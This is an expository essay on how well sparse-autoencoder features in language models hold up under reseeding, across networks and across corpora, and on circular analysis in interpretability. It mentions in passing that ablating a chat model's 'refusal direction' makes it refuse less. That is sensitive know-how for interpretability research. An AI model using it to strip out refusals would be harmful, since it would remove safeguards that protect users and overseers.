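The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A value of 1 means the two runs found the same directions, apart from order and sign. Ignoring sign is a slight weakness when validating boundaries, because two latents pointing in opposite directions would count as a perfect match even though they are active on opposite inputs.

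On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. The 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in the same model measures something different, as the table shows, so the two numbers can't be compared directly.

| Study | Network | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share with encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
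| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of 95 reruns | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Share with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both of two reruns | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |

An average of 0.80 can also hide large differences between latents. In Song and colleagues' results, the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96. A language model also rated the descriptions of paired latents as more similar when their cosine was higher, with an average of 8.3 out of 10 for pairs above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

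The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the best, while Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs that penalise total activity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found TopK SAEs less stable. With about 60 latents active at a time, 10% of latents were unstable in the TopK SAE and 0.3% in the penalised one, though the penalised SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. The studies used different layers, measures and amounts of training, and Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE for consistency. An SAE's settings can matter more than its type. When Lim and colleagues raised the number of active latents in a TopK SAE from 64 to 256, the share of stable latents fell from 64% to 3%.

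Some researchers object that an SAE can be useful without being unique. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that a single run may be enough for exploration, but that claims about causes or safety require a measured level of stability. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about a particular latent. Stability doesn't make the latent's label correct, though, and Song and colleagues warn that consistent features can still have unfaithful explanations.

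They also describe conditions under which agreement should be complete. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly with exactly $k$ active latents, and that in each SAE no two different combinations of $k$ latents produce the same activations. If the data contain enough different combinations, the two SAEs must have the same latents, apart from order and scale. For an SAE with $m$ latents, the theorem guarantees this with a suitable set of

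$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

data points. With 16 latents, three of them active, that is 940,800. In practice, Song and colleagues recovered 16 artificial features almost perfectly from 50,000 points, so far fewer can be enough.

However, the data must contain some variety. If law and formality always occurred together in the same proportion, the reruns might all agree perfectly on a single latent that merges the two.

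### Changing the number of latents

A larger SAE often splits a latent into several narrower ones, and Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which another SAE broke individual latents into more specific features. There may therefore be no single correct dictionary size for finding a boundary. In Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, SAEs with more latents agreed less across seeds.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size on artificial data with known features. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, its best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Part of this gap is probably due to the comparison itself, because the first figure includes only 80 of the latents and the second includes all 160. Still, an SAE with more latents than true features can find the right features and add others that vary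 from run to run. With only 80 latents for 800 features, both figures were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

An SAE also divides a subject more finely when that subject is more common in the data. In another of their experiments, the features formed ten groups of different frequencies, and the number of latents for a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power of 1.34. A group nine times as common as another would therefore get about 19 times as many latents.

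If the court-heavy corpus behaved like this, the SAE would divide court opinions very finely and cover all other formal prose with a few broad latents. A researcher might conclude that the network represents law in detail and diplomacy only coarsely. Rerunning with new seeds wouldn't correct this, since the corpus would have the same proportions each time.

To check whether a boundary depends on dictionary size, a researcher can train SAEs of several sizes and compare the texts that activate the original latent with the texts that activate any of the narrower latents that replace it in a larger SAE. If the two sets are nearly the same, the outer boundary has barely changed, even though the larger SAE divides the texts inside it differently.

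### What reruns on one corpus leave open

Suppose the "legal language" latent reappears in all 95 of 95 reruns with new seeds. If its chance of reappearing in each rerun were 95%, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The latent is therefore very probably stable to reseeding, and a researcher needn't worry that it was an accident of the first seed.

But the reruns don't show whether the feature detects law or formality, because they all used the same corpus. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, all 96 SAEs received the activations in the same order. Paulo and Belrose also kept the order fixed, as did Lim and colleagues, who say this probably makes the runs easier to match. If there is a one-in-ten chance of an artefact from the corpus, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, whether there are two reruns or 95.

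We might even expect a mislabelled latent of this kind to be highly stable. Formality is common in the corpus and appears in many different words and constructions, and Gerasimov and colleagues found both properties to be typical of stable latents.

### Why a stable partition can be wrong

Statisticians faced a similar problem in cluster analysis, which divides data points into groups without labelled examples. The best-known method, k-means, places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. The user has to choose $k$, and a popular way to do so is to run k-means on several samples and keep the $k$ whose groups change least.

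Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that a clustering method can give stable results even when the clusters don't correspond to real groups. If a single division of the data has the lowest average squared distance from points to their cluster centres, k-means will always find nearly that division, given enough data. For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no groups, but k-means will reliably divide them into $k$ equal intervals for any $k$.

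Another of their examples shows that a slight imbalance in the data can make a wrong division stable. Half the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other half between 12 and 16, so there are clearly two groups. If $k$ is 3, the method has to split one of them. Both splits are equally good, so the result varies between samples. But if the right-hand group has 51% of the points, splitting it gives an average squared distance of 0.823, compared with 0.843 for splitting the left-hand group. With enough data, every run will then split the right-hand group.

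These results assume that the method always finds the best possible division. In practice, k-means starts from random centres and can settle on a worse division, as SAE training can. In *Clustering stability* (2010), von Luxburg argues that this makes stability more useful in practice. With two well-separated groups and $k = 3$, k-means with a suitable starting procedure splits one group in about half the runs and the other group in the rest, and this variation shows that $k$ is too large. When $k$ is right, the results tend to be stable.

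When $k$ is too small, k-means results can be stable or unstable. von Luxburg gives an example with three groups of equal size, two of them closer together. With $k = 2$, k-means merges those two nearly every time. If one group is much larger than the others, the result is unstable. SAEs are not clustering algorithms, so this is only an analogy. But a latent that merges law with other formal prose resembles a cluster formed when $k$ is too small, which is when a stability check is least reliable at revealing the problem.

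The density of the data near a boundary matters too. Ben-David (2008), in work with von Luxburg, showed that the instability of a division is limited by the share of points close to its boundaries. If a boundary moves slightly from one run to the next, only nearby points change sides, so a boundary with few points near it looks stable. (The reverse doesn't always hold, because some boundaries in dense regions are stable as well.)

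A boundary could have few points near it because the network sharply separates two kinds of text, or because the corpus has few texts in between. On the court-heavy corpus, a boundary between court opinions and casual writing could look stable even if the reruns put the diplomatic letter on different sides of it.

### Agreement between different networks

A researcher can also look for the same feature in another network. The idea that different networks learn the same features is called universality. Each network has its own activation space, so researchers can't directly compare directions and often compare how the networks respond to the same inputs instead.

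Lim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lan and others, who found that similar sets of SAE features recur in different language models, especially in the middle layers. Lim and colleagues' own method for predicting seed stability also transferred from one model family to another. When fitted on Pythia-70M, it had an AUC of 0.77 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.82 when fitted on GPT-2 itself. The transfer required rescaling the statistics for GPT-2. They trained the SAEs for both models on text from the Pile, so the test changed the network but not the data source.

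In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. If this were right, agreement between two networks on a boundary might seem to show that the boundary also exists in the world.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Many measures compare the overall geometry of two sets of activations, and their scores for unrelated networks rise when there are more dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs to choose from, so their best score is higher by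 chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer corresponded to those of the other, and repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

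A raw score of 0.40 with a $\tau$ of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. The correlation between a common measure of overall geometry and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. A different measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Its correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

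Two networks can agree on which texts are close together without agreeing on a feature's boundary. Both could place court opinions next to other court opinions but differ on how far away a diplomatic letter is. With a fixed threshold, the letter might then count as a case of the feature in one network and not in the other.

How much two networks agree also depends on the method of comparison. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the neighbour and geometric measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they work at small or large scales. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two networks share by the whole set of criteria on which they agree, since each criterion tests a different relation between the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that measured similarity depends on the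 inputs as well as on the networks. If all the inputs came from the court-heavy corpus, two networks might appear to agree about law because the corpus had too few texts on which they could differ.

Shuffling the inputs tests whether the networks are more similar than unrelated ones would be, but it can't show why they are similar. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to the distribution of the training data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared model of whatever generates their observations. For language models, those observations come largely from the web, and their training sets often overlap.

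Suppose law and formality usually occur together in the text used to train two language models. Both models might learn one merged feature, and their agreement would be good evidence that both have it, but calling it "legal language" in either model would be a mistake. For comparisons between models, the table of shared items therefore needs one column for the text each model was trained on and another for the text used to compare them. Two models with little training text in common would provide a better test, provided they were compared on passages where law and formality don't occur together.

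## Separating the data that draw a boundary from the data that test it

Measurements can agree on the wrong boundary because they share a corpus or, more ordinarily, because the same examples were used to find the boundary and to confirm it. Suppose a researcher labels 100 passages as legal or not legal, searches an SAE for the latent that best matches the labels, and then reports how well it matches them. The researcher chose the latent because it fit those passages, so some of the reported fit comes from that selection. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping.

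### How reused examples confirm a boundary

If an SAE has 16,384 latents that respond only to noise, the correlation between any one latent and the labels over 100 passages has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The highest of 16,384 such correlations lies about four standard deviations above zero, so the best latent will have a correlation of about 0.4 with the labels, whatever they are. A significance test that ignores the search over latents would give a $p$ of about 0.00004. On 100 new passages, the same latent's correlation should be about zero, give or take 0.1.

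Even a latent with a true correlation of 0.3 with law will usually have a measured correlation between 0.2 and 0.4, so it will often score below a noise latent. When it does score highest, chance has probably inflated the reported correlation. More labels help, since the best noise latent reaches only 0.04 over 10,000 passages, but people rarely label that many by hand.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against the practice of searching a brain scan for the region that responded most strongly to something, then measuring the response in the same scan. A simulation published by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the effect. The simulated region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. When the researchers outlined the region by selecting places where the response to A exceeded the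 response to D, the response to A also appeared to exceed the response to B ($p$ < 0.01), because the selection favoured places where noise had raised the response to A. The false difference disappeared when they outlined the region using independent data.

Circular analysis can occur even without a search through thousands of candidates. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons, then divide the neurons by their baseline activity. The neurons that started low now seem to become more active, but some were low only by chance and would probably have risen anyway. Choosing a latent's threshold after seeing which passages it classifies correctly creates a similar bias.

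A result can also follow from something the researcher built into the analysis. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that a form of circular reasoning, presenting existing knowledge as new discovery, has affected more than 3,000 studies in that field over a decade. A dispute about the geometry of concepts in language models involved both problems.

### The claim that hierarchies form right angles

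*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studied how models represent categories that contain other categories, as "animal" contains "mammal". It used unembedding vectors, which a model has for each token in its vocabulary. A model gives a token a higher probability when that token's vector has a larger dot product with the model's final activations.

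Adding a vector for "animal" to the final activations should make animal words more likely. It shouldn't change the odds between mammal words and bird words, or it would partly be a vector for one of those. Park and colleagues proved that such a vector must have the same dot product with every animal word. They also proved that it must be at right angles, or orthogonal, to the difference between "mammal" and "bird", and to the difference between "mammal" and "animal":

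$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. Categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category at each corner. With four categories, the shape is a tetrahedron.

To test this, they used 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They whitened the unembedding vectors, centring and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They then calculated a vector for each category by linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words score alike and differ from other words. As predicted, the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent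 difference was close to zero throughout the hierarchy, meaning that the two were nearly at right angles. Llama 3 8B gave similar results. Without whitening, the vectors were no longer at right angles.

### The same geometry in random categories

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reported that the same code produced the same right angles and polytopes when critics ran it on random, meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues expanded the critique in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, where they also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The animal categories still formed polytopes, and their vectors still looked orthogonal.

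Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions four points almost never do. Finding a tetrahedron is therefore no evidence of how the model organises animals.

The critics pointed out that random directions in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening pushes vectors further apart. This only partly explains the right angles, because the predicted right angle is between the parent's vector and a difference that includes that vector. If "animal" and "mammal" had unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal minus animal" would be about −0.71. Park and colleagues did find cosines far from zero when they assigned each category a random parent.

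The missing part of the explanation is that the two vectors came from overlapping words, since every mammal word is also an animal word. In a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which removes all meaning but keeps the overlap. The right angles remained. They showed why with a simplified calculation that uses the average of a category's word vectors in place of their usual estimate. Let the parent have $N$ words and the child $M$ of those, and let the word vectors be random, with squared length $d$ and right angles between them. If $v_w$ is the parent's average and $v_z$ the child's, then

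$$v_w \cdot v_z = \frac{Md}{NM} = \frac{d}{N}, \qquad v_w \cdot v_w = \frac{Nd}{N^2} = \frac{d}{N}$$

The products $v_w \cdot v_z$ and $v_w \cdot v_w$ are equal, so $v_w \cdot (v_z - v_w) = 0$ for any words. For example, the vector for a parent category of "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond" would be orthogonal in this sense to the difference between it and the vector for a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

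The critics also found that joy and sadness looked orthogonal, although they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. One of the original authors replied that this plot had never estimated a vector for joy. When that vector was estimated directly, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, perhaps because both lists contain emotion words. The critics remained concerned about steering, since pushing a model away from sadness would not then push it towards joy.

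### What survived the split

To reduce the overlap, Park and colleagues independently drew a random 70% of the words in each category and recalculated the vectors. The cosines stayed near zero with the real unembedding vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones, which is much too far from zero to be chance in 2,048 dimensions. They concluded that the right angles reflect the meanings of the words.

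The two samples still share about 49% of the child's words. The earlier calculation also explains the −0.2. The parent's dot product with the child is still $d/N$, but its dot product with itself rises to $d/(0.7N)$ because it now averages fewer words. If the child has 40% of the parent's words, the cosine is −0.21. The cosine for the shuffled vectors is no longer zero, but only because the parent's estimate shares more words with itself than with the child's estimate.

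Real animal words have a lot in common, so different samples of them give nearly the same vector, and splitting the data changes little. This is good evidence that the vector captures something the words share, but weaker evidence for the right angles, because a made-up parent category could pass the same test. Suppose we invent the category "animal or vehicle", with equal numbers of each. If $a$ and $v$ are the average vectors for animals and vehicles, the parent is $(a+v)/2$ and the child-minus-parent difference for animals is $(a-v)/2$. Their dot product is $(|a|^2-|v|^2)/4$, so they are at right angles whenever the two averages have the same length. The paper's controls don't include a made-up parent of real categories.

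The results on held-out words are more convincing. Park and colleagues calculated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 with the real unembedding vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. Overlap between parent and child categories cannot produce that difference. Related categories with few words in common, such as "mammal" and "bird", also had similar vectors in the real model but nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling.

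Another of their tests did measure a vector's effect on the same full word lists they had used to calculate it. Adding the vector for "animal rather than plant" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the discriminant analysis that produced the vector had already looked for a direction that separated those words in roughly this way.

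When Golechha and colleagues presented their critique at a 2025 conference, they still maintained that random data give similar results. They seem to be correct about the polytopes and at least partly correct about the right angles. The evidence that categories have reproducible vectors holds despite their objections.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They found that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often in text. From this, they proved that the main directions of variation among word vectors should separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They confirmed this in word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and found the same pattern in Gemma's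 unembedding vectors. The hierarchy is real, but it may come from word statistics without any mechanism specific to hierarchies, and the right angles need only be approximate.

None of this necessarily applies to SAE latents. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, whereas SAEs are usually trained on earlier layers.

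### Held-out examples and disjoint estimation sets

The basic remedy is to set some passages aside for testing before the search begins. The researcher lists every step that uses examples, including training the SAE, choosing the latent, setting its threshold and writing its label, and keeps the test passages out of all of them. SAE training is easy to overlook, and it may have used the whole corpus before anyone set passages aside. The researcher then fixes the latent, threshold and label, and runs the test once. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the result needs new test passages.

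Holding out examples makes the search less reliable. If a researcher splits 100 labelled passages in half, the best noise latent will reach a correlation of about 0.5 on the search half, which makes a real but modest latent even harder to find. One solution is to test the best 20 latents from the search half on the test half and require a $p$ below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, for each.

Claims about how two directions are related need disjoint estimation sets, meaning that no example contributes to both estimates. Testing a parent and a child category takes three sets of words, because the parent's vector appears twice in the formula. The researcher can calculate the child's average $c$ from one set and separate parent averages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, from the other two. If the orthogonality claim holds, $c \cdot p_2$ and $p_1 \cdot p_2$ should be equal and clearly above zero. With shuffled vectors, both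 would be near zero. This design requires enough words for three good averages, and each parent set has to represent the whole category, including some of the child's words. The invented category "animal or vehicle" would still pass, so it remains useful as a null model.

### Tests that allow for clustering

Held-out passages can test the legal latent because their labels come from a human reader, not from the activations. Holding out data doesn't work when the same measurements are used both to define the groups and to test the difference between them.

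Biologists often sort cells into types by gene activity and then use the same data to test whether the types differ in gene activity. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 100 points from a single population, divided them into three clusters and tested for a difference between two of the clusters. Over 2,000 simulations, the ordinary test gave far too many small $p$-values. It also failed when they found the clusters in one half of the data, assigned the points in the other half to the nearest clusters, and tested only that second half.

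If a boundary drawn through one half of a network's activations also separates the other half, that is no evidence of two kinds of text, because splitting any varied data at a boundary produces two groups that differ. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the first half suggests a boundary at 0. In the second half, the points above 0 will average about 0.8 and the points below it about −0.8, because the researcher sorted them by value. With 50 points on each side, the difference is about 13 times its standard error, although there is only one population.

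Gao and colleagues solve this problem by comparing the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same clusters. Their method moves the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and finds the distances at which the algorithm would still identify them. The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that it is among those distances.

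Take two clusters of 20 points each, measured on two features with a variance of 1. Let their centres be 1.5 apart, and suppose the algorithm finds the same clusters whenever the distance is at least 1.4. The ordinary test gives

$$p = e^{-1.5^2/0.2} \approx 0.00001$$

The corrected test gives

$$p = e^{-(1.5^2-1.4^2)/0.2} \approx 0.23$$

Most of the apparent evidence came from the clustering.

The test assumes normally distributed data, independent observations, and independent features with the same known variance. Network activations fit these assumptions poorly, because their dimensions are correlated and neighbouring tokens depend on each other. The test also holds some other aspects of the data fixed to make the calculation feasible, which can make real differences harder to detect. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the method to k-means by requiring the same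 assignments at every step of the algorithm, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to a single feature. Applying the method to an SAE would mean working out which activations would have led to the same latents after a long training run, which is probably impractical.

### Splitting each observation in two

Data thinning avoids the sorting problem by dividing each observation instead of the set of observations. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) splits each value into two independent parts that add up to the original. The researcher finds the groups with one part and tests them with the other. Each document appears in both parts and keeps its group, so the researcher doesn't have to sort new documents by the values under test.

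The method is simplest for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. If a latent is active on 10 tokens of a document, the researcher assigns each token to one of two parts by tossing a coin, and might get 6 in one part and 4 in the other. For a normally distributed value $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the first part is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $x/2$ and variance $\sigma^2/4$, and the second part is $x$ minus the first.

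The parts are independent only if the distribution is right. For normal data, the researcher must know the variance. If the assumed variance is $\tilde\sigma^2$, Neufeld and colleagues show that the covariance between two equal parts is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(\sigma^2 - \tilde\sigma^2)$$

If the true variance is 5 but the assumed variance is 3, the two parts have a correlation of 0.25, so some of the noise that shaped the groups is also in the test data. Counts cause a similar problem when a latent's active tokens come in bursts, because the counts then vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

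*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that single yes-or-no observations, such as whether a latent was active on a given token, can't be thinned. A network produces the same raw activations every time it reads the same text, so they have no measurement noise, and it isn't clear what variance the researcher should use to thin them. Thinning is therefore more promising for counts over whole documents than for raw activations.

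### What a random split leaves in both halves

All these remedies address the reuse of examples or measurements. They don't correct a bias in the data source, because the data that draw the boundary and the data that test it both come from that source.

Suppose a researcher tests the "legal language" latent on 2,000 passages from the court-heavy corpus, in the same proportions as before: 900 court opinions, 100 formal passages on other subjects and 1,000 informal ones, none about law. A detector of formality alone still correlates at about 0.90 with the label "legal" and classifies 95% of the passages correctly. If the researcher splits the passages at random, each half has nearly the same mix, so the latent scores about 0.90 on both the search half and the test half. The held-out test shows that the match is not a fluke of the search, but it provides no evidence that the latent detects law.

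A random split of passages may not give independent halves, because passages from one court case can end up in both. A latent that responds to the name of a company in a long lawsuit would then pass the held-out test. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%. If the 900 court passages come from 45 opinions, with 20 passages each and a correlation of 0.3 between passages from the same opinion, the formula for the effective number of measurements shows that they carry about as much information as 134 independent passages.

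Splitting by larger units removes more of what the halves have in common.

| Unit of the split | What it keeps out of the test half | What both halves can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The passages used in the search | Cases, judges, period and mix of texts |
| Document | Names and facts from the cases used in the search | Judges, period and mix of texts |
| Author | The habits of the judges used in the search | Legal conventions, period and mix of texts |
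| Period | Topics and phrases found only in the earlier years | Long-standing conventions and, usually, the mix of texts |

The right unit for splitting the data depends on the suspected error. Splitting by document should be the minimum, since it takes little effort and removes the most obvious duplication. Splitting by author tests whether the latent responds to a few judges' favourite phrases, but it requires enough judges on each side. It also keeps documents whole if each has only one author.

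Of these splits, only the split by period might separate law from formality, and only by chance. If judges wrote more plainly in later years, a formality latent found in the older opinions would miss some of the newer ones. But a real legal latent could also miss them if legal vocabulary had changed, so a failure would need further investigation.

Any of these splits is more informative if the researcher reports results separately for each kind of text. The formality latent is 95% accurate overall but wrong about all 100 formal passages on subjects other than law. A random split will put about 50 of those in the test half, enough to show that the latent isn't specific to law. No split can test the latent on informal writing about law, because the corpus contains none.

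## Testing the boundary on a different data source

No split of the court-heavy corpus can separate law from formality, so the researcher needs passages from another source and should apply the existing boundary to them unchanged.

The network, latent, threshold and label stay fixed, as in any held-out test. The researcher picks a source in which legal content and formal style don't always occur together, and writes down which passages should activate the latent if it responds to legal content and which should if it responds to formality. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should decide which passages count as legal.

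The test should also include court opinions from the new source. If the latent does not activate on those either, something else about the source, such as its formatting, has probably affected the measurement.

### Applying an old boundary or learning a new one

Applying the old boundary to the new source shows whether it still sorts inputs correctly. Training a new SAE or probe on that source and comparing it with the old one shows whether the method would have found the same boundary from other data. These tests are easy to confuse, but their results can differ. The "legal language" latent might correctly pick out legal messages on a gardening forum, even if an SAE trained on that forum had no such latent because law came up too rarely.

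Comparing the directions of two learned boundaries can also mislead. Suppose activations vary independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 1 on the second. One probe adds the two coordinates, and another subtracts the second from the first. Their directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero, but their scores have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98.

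Latents from different data sources can also appear to match when their meanings differ. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs trained on astronomy papers with ones trained on machine-learning papers. Most latents had no close counterpart, and some pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 had similar wording but unrelated meanings. In one pair, one latent was for substructure in dark matter and galaxies, and the other was for subgraphs. A safer comparison applies both boundaries to the same passages, drawn from both sources, and counts how often they disagree.

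### One BERT neuron in several corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known warning about relying on one data source. The researchers collected about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two Wikipedia datasets and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer asked what particular songs meant. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each source alone would have suggested a clear label, but the labels would have been different.

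The neuron wasn't unusual. Both annotators in a pair found a pattern in 80% of neurons' sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions had patterns in 82% of sets, about the same as neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each source occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's source. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The top ten sentences for any direction come from the far edge of the region, so they are often close together and share a theme. Similarly, a city's ten northernmost restaurants may have a lot in common because they are in one neighbourhood, but we can't infer from them what northern restaurants are like elsewhere.

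Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept does so only within one source's region. A local concept is a cluster with no direction of its own. To look for directions, they sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In any single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. That is more than the roughly 0.5% expected if trends in the four sources were unrelated, which is evidence that some directions are global. Still, more than nine in ten of the trends found in one source were missing from at least one of the others.

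Their method also had no fixed threshold. It always returned the top ten sentences, however weakly they activated the neuron, and for most pairs of sources the activation ranges of those sentences didn't overlap. Applying the same threshold to every source might therefore have removed some of the conflicting patterns.

### One vision model and two image collections

A year later, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem in a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. The researchers kept the network and the explanation methods the same and changed only the labelled images, using two collections, ADE20k and Pascal.

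One method labels each neuron with the concept that best matches its activity. Of 123 neurons, 60 had very different labels on two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. A neuron's score for its label from the other dataset was usually too low to count as a match, which suggests that most of these neurons were not responding to both concepts.

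Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted Kim and colleagues' kind of concept vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the images, using ADE20k for one set and Pascal for the other. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.08. The researchers suspected that this was because the collections contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A low cosine doesn't prove that two vectors sort images differently, as the example of the two probes shows. Applying each vector to the other collection would test that directly.

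They advised using labelled images that resemble the network's training data. That makes sense for describing how a network usually behaves, but it is a poor way to test a boundary because the images probably contain the same coincidences as the training data.

### How much an SAE depends on its corpus

The training corpus also influences which latents an SAE learns. The clearest case study concerns refusal. In chat models, researchers can find a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and removing this direction makes a model refuse less. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, but one used the Pile and the other used chatbot conversations.

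The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's most important latent for this task was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's closest match to the refusal direction responded more broadly to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a latent specific to them. Standard scores barely reflected this difference, with the Pile SAE explaining 75% of the variance on chat text and the chat SAE explaining 81%.

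They then trained SAEs on the base model, the version without chat training. A base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this feature, the SAE's training data mattered more than the choice of model. However, they trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so the random seed may explain part of the difference.

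A separate comparison on GPT-2 small in early 2025 suggests that an SAE's latents usually depend more on the corpus than on the seed. About 55% of latents matched when only the seed changed. The match fell to 29% between SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections, and to 6% between SAEs trained on RedPajama and a collection of simple children's stories.

Comparisons of SAEs trained on different corpora should use the same number of tokens from each corpus. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026) reports that, for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. A small legal corpus and a large general one could therefore produce different latents because of their sizes alone.

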